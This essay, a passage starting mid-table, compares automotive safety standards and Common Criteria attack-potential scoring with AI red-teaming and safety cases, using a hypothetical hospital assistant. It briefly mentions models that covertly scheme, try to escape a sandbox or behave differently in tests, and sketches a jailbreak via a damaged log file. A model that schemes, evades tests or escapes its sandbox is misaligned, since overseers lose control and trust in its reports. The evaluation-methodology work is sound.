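| Declared domain of use | Operational design domain, with its own standard (ISO 34503) | Risk scenarios that the developer writes | The users, languages, tools and conversation lengths that the tests covered |
| Acceptance criterion set before testing | ISO 21448 requires one; thin on its value | UK principles put the requirement first, but the developer chooses it | A measurable limit that a red team could show to be breached |
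| Proof that the search could have found failures | Thin: a justification, but no detection rate | Statistical power and deliberately flawed models, as examples | A measured detection rate |
| Stopping rule | A distance fixed in advance for fleet tests; thin for searches | "At least 20 business days" in the EU Code | A length that follows from the claim |
| What a found failure obliges | Analysis of the cause, a modification, a restarted count | New safeguards if the overall risk is unacceptable | A search for the cause and for related failures |
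| Qualification of attacker and judge | Tool qualification in UL 4600, simulation checks in ISO 34505 | Qualifications for human testers | Error rates for attacking and judging software |
| Expiry of evidence | A modification restarts the process; thin on how small a change counts | Updates after material changes | A list of changes that void a result |
| Indicators after release | UL 4600 ties measured limits to claims | Foreseeable conditions, with no required limits | Limits that refute a claim about safeguards |
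| Independent assessment | Thin: UL 4600 accepts an internal assessor | Outside evaluators, with exemptions | Someone who tests the search itself |

### What the tests covered, and how safe is safe enough

A car can disable self-driving outside its operational design domain. ISO lets that domain include places, times and surroundings as well as the state of the car, such as its speed or computing power. A chatbot accepts almost any text. Suppose the developer's attacking software wrote only in English and stopped after 30 messages. Its tests would not cover a criminal who writes in Vietnamese or keeps trying for 300 messages, and nothing in the product would stop either attack. The developer could enforce part of a domain by ending every conversation after 30 messages, and it should list the untested inputs the chatbot still accepts, such as other languages.

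Car suppliers have a related problem, because they may develop a camera before they know which car will carry it. ISO 21448 has a section on such elements "out of context". In automotive safety, the supplier usually writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker checks whether the assumptions hold. A model developer could do the same for the hospitals and software firms that build on its model, for instance by stating that it assumes only certain staff accounts can run code. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns a model's capabilities in isolation, from downstream safety, which concerns a system in a particular setting. Red-teaming a bare model supplies upstream evidence, and without stated assumptions a hospital can't tell whether that evidence applies downstream.

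The acceptance criterion is even weaker. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they tolerate. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which no test result can contradict. Several companies measure their risk against that of competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking its own rule.

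ISO 21448 gives no number either, but it defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". On paper, a manufacturer therefore cannot decide alone which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer also has accident statistics to start from. The hospital developer has no comparable record of how often criminals would have succeeded without its model. So it would do better to set a limit, before testing starts, on something the testers can measure, such as the effort an attack takes.

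### When may the red team stop?

The EU Code's 20 business days are not tied to any particular claim. Suppose a red team finds a new weakness every ten days on average, fixes each one, and stops after the first week with no new findings. At that rate, about half of all weeks would have no findings by chance, so the team would probably stop within a few weeks even if the model still had hundreds of weaknesses.

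If a search still found a weakness once every ten days on average, it would have a 5% chance of finding none in the 30 days after the last change. A team that wants to claim a lower rate should therefore commit in advance to searching for 30 days after that change. ISO 21448 applies this reasoning to fleet tests, but no driving standard applies it to searches.

Slow discovery could also mean that the search is poor, so the team needs to know what percentage of weaknesses planted by an outsider the search detects. The record should describe the planted weaknesses as well as give the percentage, because people can only plant kinds of weakness they have thought of.

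### After a failure

Suppose an attack gets the hospital model to write harmful code by asking it to repair a damaged log file in Portuguese. The quick patch is to train the model to refuse that request, but under ISO 21448, engineers would first look for the triggering condition. The red team can do the same by changing one element of the request at a time. It may find that the language doesn't matter and that any file with missing lines will work. It should then try damaged files on other forbidden subjects, such as chemical weapons, because one weakness in the training may affect them all. After the repair, the team should attack the model with kinds of file it kept out of the training.

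A failure also affects the developer's existing evidence. If a person found an attack that the software had missed in four weeks of searching, the software's detection rate is probably lower than the rate measured on planted weaknesses. If the attack works on the version already public, the developer has to check past conversations for it. The EU Code does not specifically require any of these steps.

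Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, in which safety engineers track each hazard, the action assigned to it, and who accepted the risk that remains. They illustrate remaining risk with a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. In safety engineering, a named risk owner is expected to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work.

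### Who checks the attacker and the judge?

A driving simulator can detect a collision from the positions of two objects. Deciding whether a model's answer would really help a criminal takes expertise, so the judge in automated red-teaming needs more scrutiny than the program that scores a simulated driving test.

Suppose a judge model catches 90% of harmful answers in plain English but 60% of those that a jailbreak has distorted with codes or odd formatting. If a campaign produces two distorted answers, the judge misses both 16% of the time, compared with 1% for two plain ones. Reading a sample of the answers that the judge passed can still leave many harmful ones undetected. If experts read 500 of 20,000 such answers and find nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be 0.6% at 95% confidence, or 120 answers. A better check is to mix known harmful answers, distorted as jailbreaks would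 distort them, into the answers the judge reviews and count how many it catches.

The attacker model can also fail without anyone noticing. A commercial model may refuse to write attacks, or write weak ones, and the log will then contain thousands of harmless answers even if the target model is unsafe. Developers could detect this by running the same attacker against a copy of the target without safeguards, much as a robotaxi developer can test its tools on an old detector with known faults. The EU Code's suggestion of a PhD or three years of experience doesn't help here because it applies to people, not attacker models.

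### Evidence that expires

According to GlobalSpec's listing, UL 4600 covers changes in the car's surroundings, including new types of object and new kinds of behaviour. A new attack method is a similar change for a language model, so a test result should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changes the model, filter, system prompt or tools.

The rules can also become outdated. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the committee expected to update UL 4600 every year or two, with a transition period in which developers could still use the older version. A list of attacks that every red team must try would need updating far more often.

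After release, a single outsider can refute a safety case's claim that an expert needs 30 days to get past the safeguards by demonstrably doing it in five. The developer can use a bounty programme to encourage such people to come forward, and it can monitor the price of jailbreaks on criminal forums. UL 4600's indicators would have to track this kind of evidence of effort, because a count of harmful answers per million conversations leaves out those that the filter fails to recognise. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of this protection, since it sees no conversations and cannot withdraw the copies.

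The driving standards are a poor model for assessor independence. UL 4600 accepts an assessor from inside the company. Many AI companies don't promise even that, and seven of the twelve in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored 0% on internal audit. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends external "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. An outsider who attacks only the model may not notice that the tests covered the wrong requests.

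### Accidents and attacks

Developers using ISO 21448 estimate how likely a car is to encounter a hazardous scenario. Last year's frequency is a fair guide to next year's, because conditions such as low sun do not adapt to the car's software. People who attack language models do adapt, and the standard's definition of misuse excludes use "with the intention to cause harm".

A jailbreak may consist of 60 apparently random characters. Nobody would type them by accident, so an estimate based on ordinary conversations would put the risk at practically zero. That estimate would no longer hold once someone posted the characters on a forum, where others could copy them.

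The driving method works well for accidents. Suppose nurses ask the assistant about medicines, and the developer worries that it will recommend ten times the right dose. The developer can draw 30,000 of these conversations at random and have pharmacists read them. If none contains the error, the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At two minutes each, the reading takes 1,000 hours, which is cheaper than months of test driving. The sample has to be recent and come from the hospitals that will use the assistant, just as a test fleet has to drive on its customers' roads.

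For attacks, computer security has an alternative in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls. Its evaluators score how hard an attack is, which they call its attack potential. Version 3.1 of the evaluation method adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
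| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

An attack that scores up to 9 points requires basic attack potential, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. The easiest successful attack determines the product's rating.

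Suppose an expert finds a jailbreak for the hospital model in three weeks, using public information, ordinary accounts and a laptop. The jailbreak scores 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 1 for access and 0 for both information and equipment. The total is 11, so the model resists only attackers with basic potential. If the developer bans suspicious accounts and checks identities so strictly that access becomes difficult, the same jailbreak scores 20. Unlike an attack success rate, the score reflects safeguards outside the model.

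But the 20 points are the score for finding the jailbreak. Someone who copies it from a forum needs a few minutes, no expertise and one account, which scores about 1 point. Smart-card evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it. The separation matters even more for language models, because repeating a jailbreak usually takes no skill.

The points are conventions that experts agreed on, and nobody can convert them into a probability or a number of victims. An evaluator who finds no attack also has to show that the search was good enough to find one if it existed. The Common Criteria partly address this by giving evaluators design documents at the more demanding levels. Likewise, a red team's failure to find an attack is stronger evidence if the team knows the filter's rules. AI also makes the factors harder to separate, since a layman with a strong model may attack like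 an expert.

Each method suits different claims:

| Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Nurses receive a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations about medicines | Random sample of real use |
| Nobody without expertise can get harmful code within a month | Attack potential |
| Instructions hidden in an email cannot make the assistant forward patient records | Attack potential, because the sender chooses the wording |
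| Attacks on hospitals cause less than $20 million of additional damage a year | Attack effort combined with estimates of how many people attack and how long they persist |
| The model does not try to escape from its sandbox | Neither alone, because the model would be the attacker and may behave differently in tests |

ISO 21448 allows several validation targets for one acceptance criterion. A safety case for a language model could use that provision to set separate targets for accidents and attacks.

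### A one-page record

The missing items fit on one page. This record describes a hypothetical campaign by the hospital developer. In each run, the attacking software starts afresh and makes 1,000 attempts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant 4.2 with filter 17, in the same configuration as the public release |
| Claim fixed on 1 March | Fewer than 1 in 100 runs obtain harmful code |
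| Domain | English text, up to 30 messages, code tool switched on |
| Requests | 40, written by two outside security experts |
| Attacker | An open model without refusal training; a run takes one day and costs $50 |
| Judge | Caught 180 of 200 known harmful answers; experts read everything it flagged |
| Stopping rule | 20 fresh runs after the last change |
| First round | 1 of 20 runs succeeded, with a damaged log file |
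| Response | Retraining; 60 disguises kept out of the training all failed; the head of security accepted the remaining risk |
| Second round | 0 of 20 runs succeeded |
| Detection rate | The same search broke 14 of 20 copies with planted weaknesses: 9 of 10 in the filter, 5 of 10 in the refusal training |
| Independence | An outside laboratory planted the weaknesses and kept them secret |
| Expiry | 30 June, or any change to the model, filter, instructions or tools |
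| Indicator | 20 fresh runs a month; 7 successes refute the claim below |
| Strongest claim permitted | Within this domain and for these requests, at most 15% of runs by this attacker succeed (95% confidence) |
| Not tested | Human attackers, other languages, images, longer conversations |

The second round of 20,000 attempts produced no confirmed success, yet the developer missed its target by a factor of 15. Attempts within a run are not independent, because the software builds on its earlier ones, so only the 20 runs count as separate trials. If 13.9% of runs led to a detected success, the chance of seeing none in 20 runs would be 5%, which makes 13.9% the 95% upper confidence limit. Because the judge detects only 90% of harmful answers, the limit on actual successes rises to about 15%.

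An attacker who pays $500 for ten runs could have up to an 81% chance of success. To support the claim of 1 in 100, the developer would have needed about 330 clean runs, costing roughly $16,500. It could have calculated this on 1 March, before it chose to do 20 runs. The permitted claim is so weak that six successes in the next 20 runs would not refute it, although even one should reopen the investigation.

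If the engineers thought beforehand that a weakness of the planted kinds was 50% likely, a clean search with a 70% detection rate reduces that to 23%. The rate was measured on only 20 copies, so it could be as low as 49%, which would leave the probability at 34%. Measuring the rate costs up to $20,000, 20 times the price of the second round, because the search has to run in full on every copy. Developers will dislike the ratio, but a search with an unknown detection rate proves little.

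On the Common Criteria scale, the software's attacks score about 4 points (3 for a proficient programmer and 1 for access). The record therefore can't support a claim about the expert who spends three weeks on an attack. That claim needs a second campaign with human testers and a separate record that counts hours worked instead of runs.

### Should AI developers copy safety engineering?

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to borrow more from safety engineering. AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that justification fails if they leave out the techniques those industries use. Feakins and colleagues also object to one proposal for turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system. A standard evidence record avoids this objection because it specifies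 what developers disclose about a test without prescribing the argument. Koopman said something similar when UL 4600 appeared, telling Mobility Engineering Technology, "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case."

Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of that risk would appear to be infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which lets a developer stop when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it achieves. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is grossly disproportionate, so the principle would never allow a release. Somebody has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability, and safety engineering does not settle which to do.

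Habli and colleagues consider the whole system in which a model operates. Their argument has separate parts for ethics, the wider system, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models, with red-teaming in the last. In their view, a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, since a would-be poisoner also needs materials and the intention to use them. This helps correct a developer who treats red-teaming as the whole safety case, but it helps less with misuse by strangers, because the developer controls little of the wider system beyond its own filters and accounts.

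Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how confident a decision-maker could be in such an argument, using seven connected parts of a safety case that claims a model cannot help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, a decision-maker would need 99.3% confidence in each part, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be only about 70%. A red-team result with a detection rate of 70% is far below 99.3%. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the claim needs all of them, and several different arguments for the same claim could give higher confidence. ISO 26262 specifies how much rigour each level of risk requires, and Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard.

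They also propose using language models as the experts who estimate these probabilities. Others can repeat the procedure, so it is easier to check than a private judgement. But the estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may give similar estimates because they share the same mistakes.

Other researchers doubt that developers should rely on safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case requires researchers to argue that a model is safe. He expects bad safety cases because the company would probably not stop if the argument failed. He would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence for and against danger, with comments from outsiders who have no financial interest in the company.

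The history of safety cases gives him some support. A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, although it had been judged safe in its safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the loss, recalled in a speech that the document missed obvious risks and that the system had produced "paper safety". He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues reply that the defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

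Safety cases for frontier AI may also be premature. None of the work on them that Feakins and colleagues list had been formally peer reviewed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rates arguments by how practical they are, how much confidence they can give and whether they will work for very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect early cases to argue that models lack dangerous abilities. If capabilities keep growing, that will stop being true, and developers will depend on safeguards, and on red-teaming to test them, as the stakes rise.

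The main objection to Greenblatt's proposal is that developers should have to show that a model is safe, whereas a report that merely lists evidence might let them proceed because nobody has proved the model dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers but doubts that a poor safety case would make anyone stop them. As a compromise, he suggests that developers could write a safety case and include it in the risk report for outsiders to criticise.

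The evidence record would work in either a risk report or a safety case, since citing 20,000 failed attacks leaves the same gaps in both. The record could also become paperwork that doesn't improve safety, if a company fills in every field but plants only weaknesses that it knows the search will find.
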